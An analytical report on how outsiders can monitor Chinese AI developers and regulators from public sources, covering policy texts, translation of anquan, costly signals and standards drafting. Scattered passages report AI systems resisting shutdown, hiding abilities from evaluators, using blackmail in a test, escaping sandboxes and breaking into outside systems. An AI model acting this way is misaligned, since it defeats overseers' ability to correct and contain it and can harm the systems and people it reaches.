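# Monitoring Chinese AI Development and Safety Practice from Public Sources

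## What outsiders want to learn, and how a public trace becomes evidence

Monitoring Chinese AI from public sources means using material anyone can obtain to work out what China's AI developers and regulators do. The sources are policy texts, draft standards, research papers, job advertisements, procurement notices, company filings, developers' own reports, and tests of released models. Most outsiders depend on them because they cannot get test results directly from Chinese laboratories. The work has become more pressing as the models have improved. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers with strong systems for coding, reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model takes a series of actions on its own). These developers release their models with open weights, so anyone may download, run and modify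 them.

Much of what outsiders want to learn concerns frontier safety posture, meaning what a developer or government does, rather than says, about severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are large-scale harms from AI, mainly through cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control (失控), in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily stop it.

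An observer may want to know four things: what officials and companies say, what the rules require, what developers do, and what their models can do. Safety posture consists mainly of what developers do, but most published material covers statements and rules. Much bad analysis comes from treating evidence about one of these four things as evidence about another.

### The institutions and the people who watch them

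The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts most AI safety standards. CAICT, a think tank and testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs safety evaluations that companies register for, according to ChinAI's report on the 2026 round. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies and that its main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported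 institute that also trains its own models. The leading developers include DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Most foreign readers rely on a small number of collectors and translators for Chinese material, so anything these few people leave out can also be missing from almost everything written abroad. Concordia AI, a group based in Beijing and Singapore, takes part in Chinese safety work as well as observing it. It publishes regular briefs in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* and runs its own tests of models. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in *ChinAI*. ChinaTalk and the China Media Project publish commentary, as does Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

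### Where the four questions come apart

Official language on severe AI risks has become very direct. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under CAC's guidance, cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. It sees signs of recursive self-improvement in AI and calls for vigilance over whether AI development will outpace human foresight and control. It also makes innovation the first priority. Other official sources have been less concerned. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control from artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low governance priority because it thought the near-term likelihood was low.

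None of this obliges a developer to do anything. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of the 2025 edition, describes a regulator that has not rushed to add binding law since its generative-AI rules and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. The tests CAC has imposed have often covered something other than severe risk. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, drawing on Financial Times reporting from 2024, describes government tests in which models had to answer questions about politically sensitive topics and could refuse no more than 5% of them. A Fudan University laboratory gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That rate does not measure severe risk, so the gap is not evidence that ByteDance's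 chatbot is safer in that respect.

Developers' practices are harder to observe. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of dispatches from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, includes assessments from two informed visitors that conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different evidence. Alvin Wang Graylin reported that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He was judging how labs set their priorities, based on conversations that no public document records. Paul Triolo saw a major evolution in thinking and called President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety groundbreaking. His evidence was mostly speeches, panels and a growing set of institutions.

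The gap between rules and conduct also exists outside China. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 companies worldwide published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary. In most places, then, outsiders cannot learn what a developer does about severe risks by reading the law.

A model's capabilities are the only thing outsiders can investigate without anyone's permission, at least when the weights are open, but they are separate from the developer's safety practice. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. The incident doesn't show whether Moonshot had run a similar test, or what it did with the result.

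Most public evidence comes from eight kinds of source, and hardly any of them has the foreign analyst as its intended reader.

| Source | Who writes it | For whom | Main question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy documents and speeches | Party and government bodies | Lower-level officials, companies, foreign governments | What officials say; sometimes what rules require |
| Standards and their drafts | TC260, with companies and institutes | Developers and testing bodies | What rules require, or may soon require |
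| Research papers | Scientists at universities and developers | Other scientists | What developers do; what models can do |
| Job advertisements | Developers' hiring teams | Applicants | What developers do, or plan to do |
| Tender notices (requests for bids) and award notices (records of who won) | Public bodies that buy | Bidders, auditors | What the state does; sometimes what developers do |
| Regulatory registers and stock-exchange filings | Regulators; companies and their lawyers | The public; investors | What rules require; what developers do |
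| Safety disclosures (specific test results for a named model) | Developers | Users, customers, regulators | What developers do; what models can do |
| Tests of released models | Outside evaluators, some of them Chinese | Policymakers, researchers | What models can do |

### From an internal act to a finding

Before an event inside a company appears in an analyst's report, it leaves a trace, somebody publishes the trace, somebody else collects it, and the analyst interprets it. Each step has its own typical errors. ByteDance's reorganisation of its safety work in October 2026 is a convenient example to follow through these steps.

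Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, told its staff in an internal email that it would create a department named "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". Lianhe Zaobao, in *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, reported that the department's head answers directly to the head of Seed and that its remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The usual error in reading a trace like this email is to treat it as the act one cares about. The email announces a department, which doesn't establish that anyone has tested a model. Seed's existing Responsible AI team and some of its chat-model staff were to move into the new department, so some of its work may be existing work under a new name, and the email doesn't show how much.

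Publication also affects which traces outsiders see. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, carried the story on 13 October. Somebody allowed or arranged that. A company has more reason to let such an email out than one that cuts a safety team's budget, so published traces are unlikely to be a fair sample of what happens inside the company. By 15 October, Seed had itself publicly opened a worldwide search for ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

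The errors at the collection stage are missed items, double counting and changes in wording. For example, Lianhe Zaobao's report and UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* very probably go back to the same text, because their sentences on Seed's internal thinking match almost word for word. They could be mistaken for separate confirmation because UDN credited The Paper, while Lianhe Zaobao credited two other Chinese outlets.

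The wording also changed between reports. UDN reported, with the hedge "it is understood" (據了解), that Seed is the first frontier lab in mainland China to set up a *separate* safety and alignment department, since other labs have mostly placed such work inside company-wide compliance. *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, published later by The News International, has neither the hedge nor the word "separate" and calls Seed the first Chinese frontier lab with a safety and alignment division. A reader could easily conclude that no other Chinese lab had anyone working on safety and alignment. The meaning of another sentence changed too. In the Chinese reports, Seed regards safety as a core capability that decides whether models can go into large-scale use, which is a commercial reason for the department. In the later English version, safety and alignment are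 the capabilities "that can be deployed at scale".

An analyst's own assumptions affect how they interpret a source. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and people close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice it means security and information control. Always translating it as "safety" rather than "security" will lead an analyst to find more concern about catastrophe and less censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), for example, disputed Singer's reading that leading American and Chinese developers shared a surprising consensus on safeguards. It stressed the Party's political goals and a state conception of safety that it considered unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

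Observers' habits also affect how they interpret evidence. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that when judging adversaries' intentions, political leaders rely on their own theories and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies focus on the military inventories they are organised to count. People who read policy texts for a living are presumably likewise tempted to favour the evidence they are used to handling.

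The evidence in the ByteDance case shows only that Seed told its staff it would put its alignment and severe-risk work in a separate department near the top of the organisation, and that it advertised for ten people. This is evidence about what a developer does, but it doesn't establish how safe any model is.

### How far a sign should move a judgment

The likelihood ratio gives a way to say how much such a finding is worth. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

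likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the claim is that a developer tests its flagship models for help with biological weapons before each release, and that an analyst starts by giving this a 25% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. The developer then announces a preparedness department. The analyst guesses that 60% of developers that run such tests would make an announcement like this, and 20% of those that do not. The ratio is 3, the posterior odds are 1 to 1, and the probability rises to 50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

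The result depends heavily on the 20%. If half of the developers without any such tests would announce a department anyway, because investors like it or a regulator has hinted at it, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability reaches only about 29%. An encouraging sign is therefore weaker evidence if companies without the practice it suggests would often produce it too. Retellings of one email add almost no evidence, since they would follow the first story whether or not the claim was true. Silence also has a ratio, which is harder to estimate.

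### Cheap statements and costly acts

Costly signals tend to be better evidence, because an insincere sender is less likely to send them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down or failed to deliver. Its brief *Decoding Intentions* describes four mechanisms. A sender ties its hands by committing itself in front of an audience that can punish a retreat. Sunk costs are those the sender accepts from the start, such as building a testing facility. Instalment costs begin later and recur, as with continued verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does next; CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains the underlying difficulty in strategic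 situations generally, which is that people cannot credibly convey private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it.

By this test, many Chinese safety statements are weak evidence because they take little effort to make, as do many made elsewhere. AI Safety in China recorded that seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. These constrain the companies only to the extent that someone can check compliance and would object publicly to a breach. The News International also reported that ByteDance promised its new team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. Keeping that promise would be a real and recurring expense, but outsiders can't see how the company allocates its computing power.

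Legally binding acts are a different kind of evidence, but they also need careful reading. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published 40 proposed additions to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that only part of the announcement was binding. Companies had to register covered exports immediately, while the prohibitions and licences were still a draft, open to comment for a month. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, 23 of the 40 items concern AI, and the proposed prohibitions cover systems that are good at executing malicious code, escaping sandboxes (sealed test environments) and replicating themselves. These abilities are close to those that raise concerns about loss of control. But the draft governs only exports, so a developer could comply fully and still use such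 a model within China.

A binding act also does not establish why the state took it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported a ministry spokesperson's statement that the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. An outside consultant in the same article noted that the controls cover industries in which China holds a growing edge. ChinaTalk likewise says that in recent years the catalogue has listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The text of the rule is compatible with all of these motives.

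The companies' next steps are ambiguous in the same way. By November, Ding and Anderson reported, Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had cut offensive cyber functions from new models before release. These steps meant giving up downloads or abilities that some customers want. They followed the draft closely enough to look like compliance in advance, but they also fit a genuine fear of misuse, which Tencent's chief AI scientist voiced in public that month. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since lab leaders had told Graylin in July that the company's more closed approach to some models was a business decision. Z.ai is a partial exception. It carried out security reviews and warned organisations of vulnerabilities before opening the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared, although the press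 had already reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter controls.

Safety posture concerns what developers do, so a cut in offensive capability counts toward it whatever the motive. Knowing the motive helps predict whether Tencent and Moonshot would make the same cuts again if the ministry dropped the draft.

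## Translating and ranking policy documents

Outsiders probably quote policy documents more than any other Chinese source. They are easy to get, since ministries post them online and Xinhua, the state news agency, often reports them the same day. But before a text can support a finding, somebody has to notice it, decide it is worth translating, translate it, work out how much authority it carries, and compare it with earlier documents.

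### Who translates, and what they pick

The US government used to do much of this work. In 1941 it began monitoring foreign broadcasts through what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), which the CIA ran after the war. FBIS translated Chinese radio and newspapers in bulk, and university libraries received its daily reports, so scholars and intelligence analysts read much of the same English text. A new Open Source Center absorbed FBIS in 2005, and public subscriptions ended in 2013. For Chinese AI policy, outsiders now depend largely on small projects with a narrower focus.

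DigiChina, which began at the think tank New America in 2017 and later moved to Stanford University, translated major digital-policy texts in full, including the State Council's 2017 AI plan. CSET also translates whole documents and begins each translation with a record of its source. China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), and CSET's translation names all eight in Chinese and English. It also records that they settled the text on 25 December 2025 and posted it on 7 January 2026. Readers need to distinguish the two kinds of date to judge whether a policy was a response to a particular event.

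CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs Scout, a feed of Chinese technology news with short English summaries. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists the editors' 29 picks for May to July. Most are about chips, robots, funding and market share, and four are CSET translations of government texts. None of the 29 summaries mentions loss of control or biological weapons. That is reasonable for a general technology feed, but someone who read only these picks could conclude that Chinese officials had no interest in either risk.

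ETO also keeps AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies tagged by status and theme. Its record for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has the status "enacted", although the framework is guidance, so a count of enacted Chinese documents would include it alongside statutes. The record's summary and tags are marked as not yet checked by a second editor.

Ding lets *ChinAI* readers vote on what he translates. For ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, they overwhelmingly chose a think-tank paper over the article about people who resist AI that he had hoped they would pick. He also acknowledges the limits of one person's reading. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), he withdrew an earlier conclusion that CAICT had narrowed its safety benchmark, because he had overlooked its detailed tests of coding models despite following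 the benchmark for almost two years.

Concordia AI selects documents for their relevance to severe risks more deliberately than the others do, and its briefs separate what a document contains from what Concordia AI thinks it implies. It is also closer to the drafting process, having joined TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Membership presumably helps it understand the drafts and gives it some stake in how the group's work is seen abroad.

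Machine translation has made choosing which documents to translate less of a bottleneck. The newsletter Sinocism published the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) with the label "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com" and put the Chinese under each English paragraph so that readers can check the translation. Readers can't tell from the label how often such translations are wrong. A general accuracy score for Chinese-to-English translation wouldn't help much either, because the errors that matter here mostly involve a few words, such as *anquan* or the verbs that separate a duty (应当, "shall") from encouragement (鼓励).

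An analyst can measure this for the texts at hand. Suppose two readers of Chinese check 100 machine-translated sentences containing such words and find five in which the translation changes the meaning. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. When a language model extracts duties or risk types from a long text, the analyst also needs to check for omissions, because a sample of the model's output won't show them.

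### When *anquan* means safety and when it means security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both names translate into the same Chinese words, so CAICT had to leave the new name in English when it reported the change in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance.

*Anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure". The translator usually has to choose, and the choice can change the apparent meaning of a text. One recurring slogan is that technology should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. AI Safety in China (2025) found it in an essay on national security and new technologies. If *anquan* is translated as "safe", the slogan seems to be about machines that people can stop. If it is translated as "secure", "controllable" can mean that China, rather than a foreign supplier, controls the technology. Chinese rules on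 banks' computer systems used the very similar phrase "secure and controllable" in that sense in the mid-2010s.

Concordia AI used "safe/secure" in its translation of the slogan, which kept both readings open. In its comment, however, it shortened the slogan to "safe, reliable, and controllable" and read it as suggesting concern about loss of control. That inference may be right, since the passage discussed AI's power to reshape civilisation. But the slogan is weak evidence for it, because an official who worried only about foreign chips could have written the same words.

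Context often shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. In an August 2024 interview that AI Safety in China summarised, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to maintain *anquan* "bottom lines" for AI. His examples of misuse were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property, although "safety bottom line" in English sounds like a limit on catastrophic capabilities. TC260's official English version of its first framework uses both words in one sentence, which mentions the "safety" of citizens' lives as well as national and "ideological security". Ding writes "safety/security" throughout, which is ugly but less likely to mislead than using only one of the words.

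*Shikong* (失控), the word for loss of control, is ambiguous. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese writing had no established definition of it for AI. In general use, it can mean that something fails to follow its rules or people's intentions, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A malfunctioning delivery robot fits the first meaning, while severe risk mostly concerns the second.

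### The ladder of authority

Once the words are clear, the analyst has to ask who issued them and in what form.

| Kind of document | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and top leaders' speeches | The 2024 Third Plenum decision | Officials, politically |
| State Council policy texts | The August 2025 "AI Plus" opinions | Ministries and local governments |
| Laws | The revised Cybersecurity Law | Everyone within the law's scope |
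| Departmental rules | The April 2026 measures on AI companions | Companies offering the service |
| Ministries' opinions and guidelines | The May 2026 policy on AI agents | Mainly lower officials; companies indirectly |
| Standards and technical frameworks | TC260's frameworks and standards | Nobody, unless a standard is mandatory or a regulator checks against it |
| Think-tank reports | CAICT's November 2025 report | Nobody |
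| Scholars' articles and draft laws | Nanjing University's "AI Basic Law" | Nobody |

The table runs roughly from most to least political authority, which is different from the order of legal force. A Party decision can redirect every ministry without creating any duty that a developer could breach. High legal rank doesn't guarantee an obligation either. The revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it. The measures on AI companions rank well below a law, yet they ban companies from offering minors virtual partners.

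Lower-ranking documents can still help predict national policy. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI pointed out that China often tries policies locally before adopting them nationally. She had identified six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on general or large models. These policies were mostly meant to promote development, with some provisions on safety testing.

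A writer can mislead readers by attributing a low-ranking text to the state. For example, *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 2025) used the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for AI risk and called for safety thresholds and worst-case planning. Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, so the headline "the Party School warns of an AI Chernobyl" would misrepresent a student's paper as the school's position.

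In September 2026, *Study Times*, the Party School's newspaper for cadres, published an article by Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Zeng warned of a "Chernobyl moment" and argued that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. The article is still one expert's opinion, but it carries more weight than Weng's paper because editors judged it suitable for a newspaper that instructs officials.

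Readers can make the same mistake with scholars' draft laws. AI Safety in China described an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had led one of the groups drafting a model AI law. Zhou wanted the State Council to have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. But he acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive law, and in April 2026 two articles in state media argued against passing one. According to Geopolitechs, much of this academic debate has had limited influence on policy.

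The drafts still have some value. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation, and officials who need a text may well borrow from scholars' drafts. The accurate claim is that a senior scholar has proposed a power to halt AI development. Saying that "China is considering" such a power would require evidence from a more authoritative source.

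### Comparing a text with its predecessor

Much of what is new in a Chinese policy document becomes visible only when it is compared with the previous version. Concordia AI compared the draft and final versions of the AI companion measures article by article. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies such as a user's suicidal thoughts. The final text requires companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The regulators also narrowed the scope to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, but tightened the protection of children. These changes suggest that they relaxed requirements that would have been expensive to meet at scale, but did not compromise on the politically popular goal of protecting children.

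If a database doesn't link the versions of a policy document, readers can end up using an outdated one. ETO's picks for May to July 2026 include CSET's translation of August 2025 draft measures on ethics reviews for AI. On 2 April, the industry ministry and nine other bodies had already issued what is very probably the final version. The draft asked institutions to set up ethics committees "where conditions permit", and the final text drops that qualification. Someone relying on the translated draft would therefore describe a weaker requirement than the one in force.

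### CAICT's report of November 2025

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a report on AI safety, which AI Safety in China summarised. CAICT proposed that regulators set priorities by how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, since they are likely but less serious. Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence get medium-to-low priority because CAICT judged their severity very high, but their near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. CAICT also said these risks need long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance. The lowest tier includes uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

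One writer could summarise this by saying that a leading state think tank considers loss of control an extremely severe risk and wants China to prepare for it. Another could write that the think tank puts loss of control in the second-lowest of four tiers, doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and says Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. Every statement in both summaries is accurate, but the summaries support opposite conclusions about China because each omits the other's points.

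An honest quotation has to include both the rank and the reason for it, which also shows where a reader might disagree with CAICT. If priority meant expected harm (severity times probability), a sufficiently severe risk would rank first even if it was unlikely. For example, again with invented numbers, a data leak with a severity of 1 and a probability of 0.9 has an expected harm of 0.9, while loss of control with a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.001 has an expected harm of 10. Without denying that the catastrophic risk exists, CAICT ranked it lower because it is unlikely and the technology is immature, which was a judgment about how regulators should use their effort now.

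The ranking should therefore change if CAICT comes to think loss of control more likely, and there are some signs that this is happening. Its January 2026 report describes OpenAI's o3 model resisting shutdown in 7 of 100 trials and an Anthropic model using blackmail in 84% of runs of one test scenario. AI Safety in China reports that, around the same time, a major state-backed testing institution, evidently CAICT, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. But the January report also says that attention worldwide has shifted from broad risks to the concrete ones that hold back industry, and most of it is advice for companies.

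The report's omission of chemical and biological weapons is harder to interpret. Concordia AI found it surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public. An omission from one report is poor evidence of what an institution thinks, especially when its head has said otherwise.

The choice of intermediary also matters. ChinAI offered a full translation of what seems to be the same report, but Ding's main takeaways don't include the priority ranking. They are CAICT's test results, a flaw that made a DeepSeek model reason endlessly, and a finding that 6% of that model's reasoning involved "sensitive categories". Ding gives the length as 40 pages and Concordia AI as 58, so they may not have had the same file. CAICT's January report has a very similar title and "2025" on its cover, so it is easy to attribute a quotation to the wrong report.

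### The agent policy and the September speech

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, China's economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called them guidelines. A Reuters story in September called them "rules" in the version published by The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong paper, and "guidelines" in The Straits Times' version, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. "Guidelines" is closer, because opinions (意见) set out what the ministries want from lower officials and companies, and normally carry no penalties of their own.

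The ministries listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, alongside data poisoning and manipulated algorithms. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Much of the ministries' document is about where to use agents. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) counts 19 priority areas, including energy, healthcare and the courts.

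"Operational" suggests agents that go wrong in everyday use, for instance by deleting a firm's records, more than AI that permanently escapes human control. Being able to reliably halt a misbehaving agent helps in both cases. The policy is best read as evidence that three powerful ministries want agents to be stoppable while they spread through the economy, not that developers have built the means to stop them. The Standard reported that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which could turn some of these wishes into requirements.

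The CAC's language became more alarming in the autumn. In Reuters' paraphrase, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that frontier models bypassing sandboxes, evading safety boundaries and attacking real production systems called for particular vigilance. Nine days later Concordia AI headlined a brief on the regulator with "loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", where AIxBio means AI combined with biology. If both describe the same speech, as the dates suggest, Reuters left out the biology. The paraphrase also doesn't show whether Wang used the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), so a careful analyst would check the Chinese text before quoting the speech as a warning about it.

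A speech by one official ranks below a joint policy of three ministries. TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, made much the same points in its framework later that month, so Wang's remarks were probably not improvised and deserve more weight. But the remarks also closely match what OpenAI's agents had done in July, when the agents escaped a test and broke into the American company Hugging Face. Less than two weeks after the speech, China's state security minister wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. Official alarm about frontier AI can therefore be about foreign models attacking China, in which case it is weak evidence of how officials want Chinese developers to behave.

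### Growing concern or political control

Analysts who have read many of these texts disagree about what they show. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in June 2025 that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, even as it invested heavily in AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) made the same case in more detail about TC260's second framework. They argued that its main audience was domestic, which would make it a better guide to official thinking than a text written for foreigners. The CAC presented it during China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations the following week, and standards bodies had already turned parts of the first edition into standards.

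In an article for the China Media Project, Colville looked at what companies must do before they can launch a model. A 2025 standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the AI Safety Commitments helped draft the standard. Colville concluded that the companies probably understood *anquan* in their pledge much as the standard uses it, with political security first.

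The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing gives development more weight than risk. By October 2026, Colville thought the Party hierarchy was "perhaps" taking catastrophic risk more seriously. The documents so far probably show growing concern about severe risks, with political control still the main purpose of regulation.

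They still differ on whether today's non-binding language will become tomorrow's obligations. The evidence is mixed but somewhat favors the China Media Project's view. Sheehan and Singer's example of guidance that hardened into standards is the labelling of AI-generated content, a rule that a government preoccupied with information would finish first. AI Safety in China found that the first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms rather than frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that frontier regulation in China relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and that regular red-teaming (adversarial testing) is not required. Developers do have the 2,000 questions to test for political content.

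More speeches won't settle this, because they would be expected under both readings. Useful evidence would be an action that a government interested only in political control would have little reason to take. For example, the CAC might hold back a model for giving too much help with biological weapons, even though it had passed every content test. The regulator has the leverage to do this, since companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while it finished its rules on generative AI. Or a burdensome clause on severe risks might survive from draft to final text while industry succeeded in softening others.

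The mandatory agent standard is the next test of these two readings. If it requires developers to show that they can stop an agent from leaving its sandbox, and sets a pass mark, the case that concern is growing will be much stronger. If the final version has detailed tests for forbidden content but only general wording about control, Colville's original reading will be better supported.

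## Reading standards drafts

Outsiders will be able to follow the mandatory standard on agents through several stages before any company has to comply with it. Chinese standards bodies publish plans, drafts and lists of contributors as they develop a standard, so an analyst can often see what the drafters considered and dropped as well as what they approved.

### From work plan to approval

A national standard begins as a proposal. If the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) accepts it, the project enters a work plan and a technical committee such as TC260 assembles a drafting group from institutes, universities and companies. The committee publishes a draft for comment, usually for about 60 days, and the group revises it. Experts then review the text before it goes for approval.

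| Stage | What usually appears in public | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Work plan | Title, committee and project number, with a Q for mandatory or a T for recommended | What the committee intends to regulate, and how firmly |
| Drafting group | Sometimes a call for participants | That work has started |
| Draft for comment | Full text, list of drafting organisations, explanatory note, deadline | The proposed requirements and the reasons for them |
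| Revision and review | Little; sometimes a table of comments and the drafters' replies | Which objections succeeded |
| Approval | Final text, number, start date, drafting organisations and individual drafters | What survived |

The letters at the start of a published standard's number show its legal force. GB marks a mandatory national standard, which companies must follow. GB/T marks a recommended one, which the Standardization Law only encourages them to adopt, although a regulator can give it practical force by checking compliance with it. GB/Z marks technical guidance, which is weaker still. Translations can easily lose this distinction. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, mentions a Chinese "standard" on identities for AI agents, but the document is numbered GB/Z 185-2026, so it is guidance.

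TC260 also issues documents under its own name, without SAC's approval. These include technical documents and practice guides, which give short, practical advice. The CAC calls the second AI Safety Governance Framework a TC260 technical document in its announcement, which Geopolitechs reproduces.

These documents come out much faster than national standards. In early 2026 an agent program called OpenClaw spread quickly in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published its first warning about it on 5 February, and AI Safety in China reported that by the spring TC260 had drafted a practice guide covering everything from installation to removal. The basic safety requirements for generative AI services took about 25 months to go from first draft to a national standard in force. TC260 published the first draft in October 2023, finished it as a technical document in February 2024,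 and consulted on a national version that May. The national standard took effect in November 2025.

The lists of drafting organisations are useful but easy to read too much into. For the second framework, the CAC credited CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, with organising the work, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgments. For the third, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's own data and technology centre, and OhmyNews counts 26 contributing bodies. Xinhua's short notice gives those two names only as examples, so CNCERT's absence from it doesn't show that CNCERT had stopped organising the work. A company's name on a list shows that it took part, but not which clauses it supported. It may have joined to learn about the rules early or to soften them.

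### A warning that disappeared

The generative AI requirements are a good case for comparing versions, because a passage on severe risks vanished from them.

An analyst first has to collect every version and match them by Chinese title, since the English translations vary. The analyst then aligns the texts by subject, because clause numbers change, and marks each provision as kept, reworded, moved, added or deleted. The drafters may have moved material from one document to another, so the comparison should also include the committee's other publications from the same period.

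*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that an initial draft mentioned "long-term risks" from AI, including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not mention them. Both versions came from a process mainly concerned with testing for bias, privacy violations and politically forbidden content. Readers can check the technical document of February 2024 to see whether the drafters removed the passage when they turned guidance into a national standard, or earlier and for some other reason.

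Much of the explanation is probably that national standards are supposed to contain requirements someone can verify, and a general warning about long-term risks gives a tester nothing to measure. TC260 may also have decided that the subject belonged elsewhere. Less than four months after the May draft, it published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which covered lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons as well as loss of human control. Alternatively, companies may have objected. A passing mention required nothing of them, but they might have feared that a national standard would later turn it into an expensive test. Or officials may have lost interest in long-term risks.

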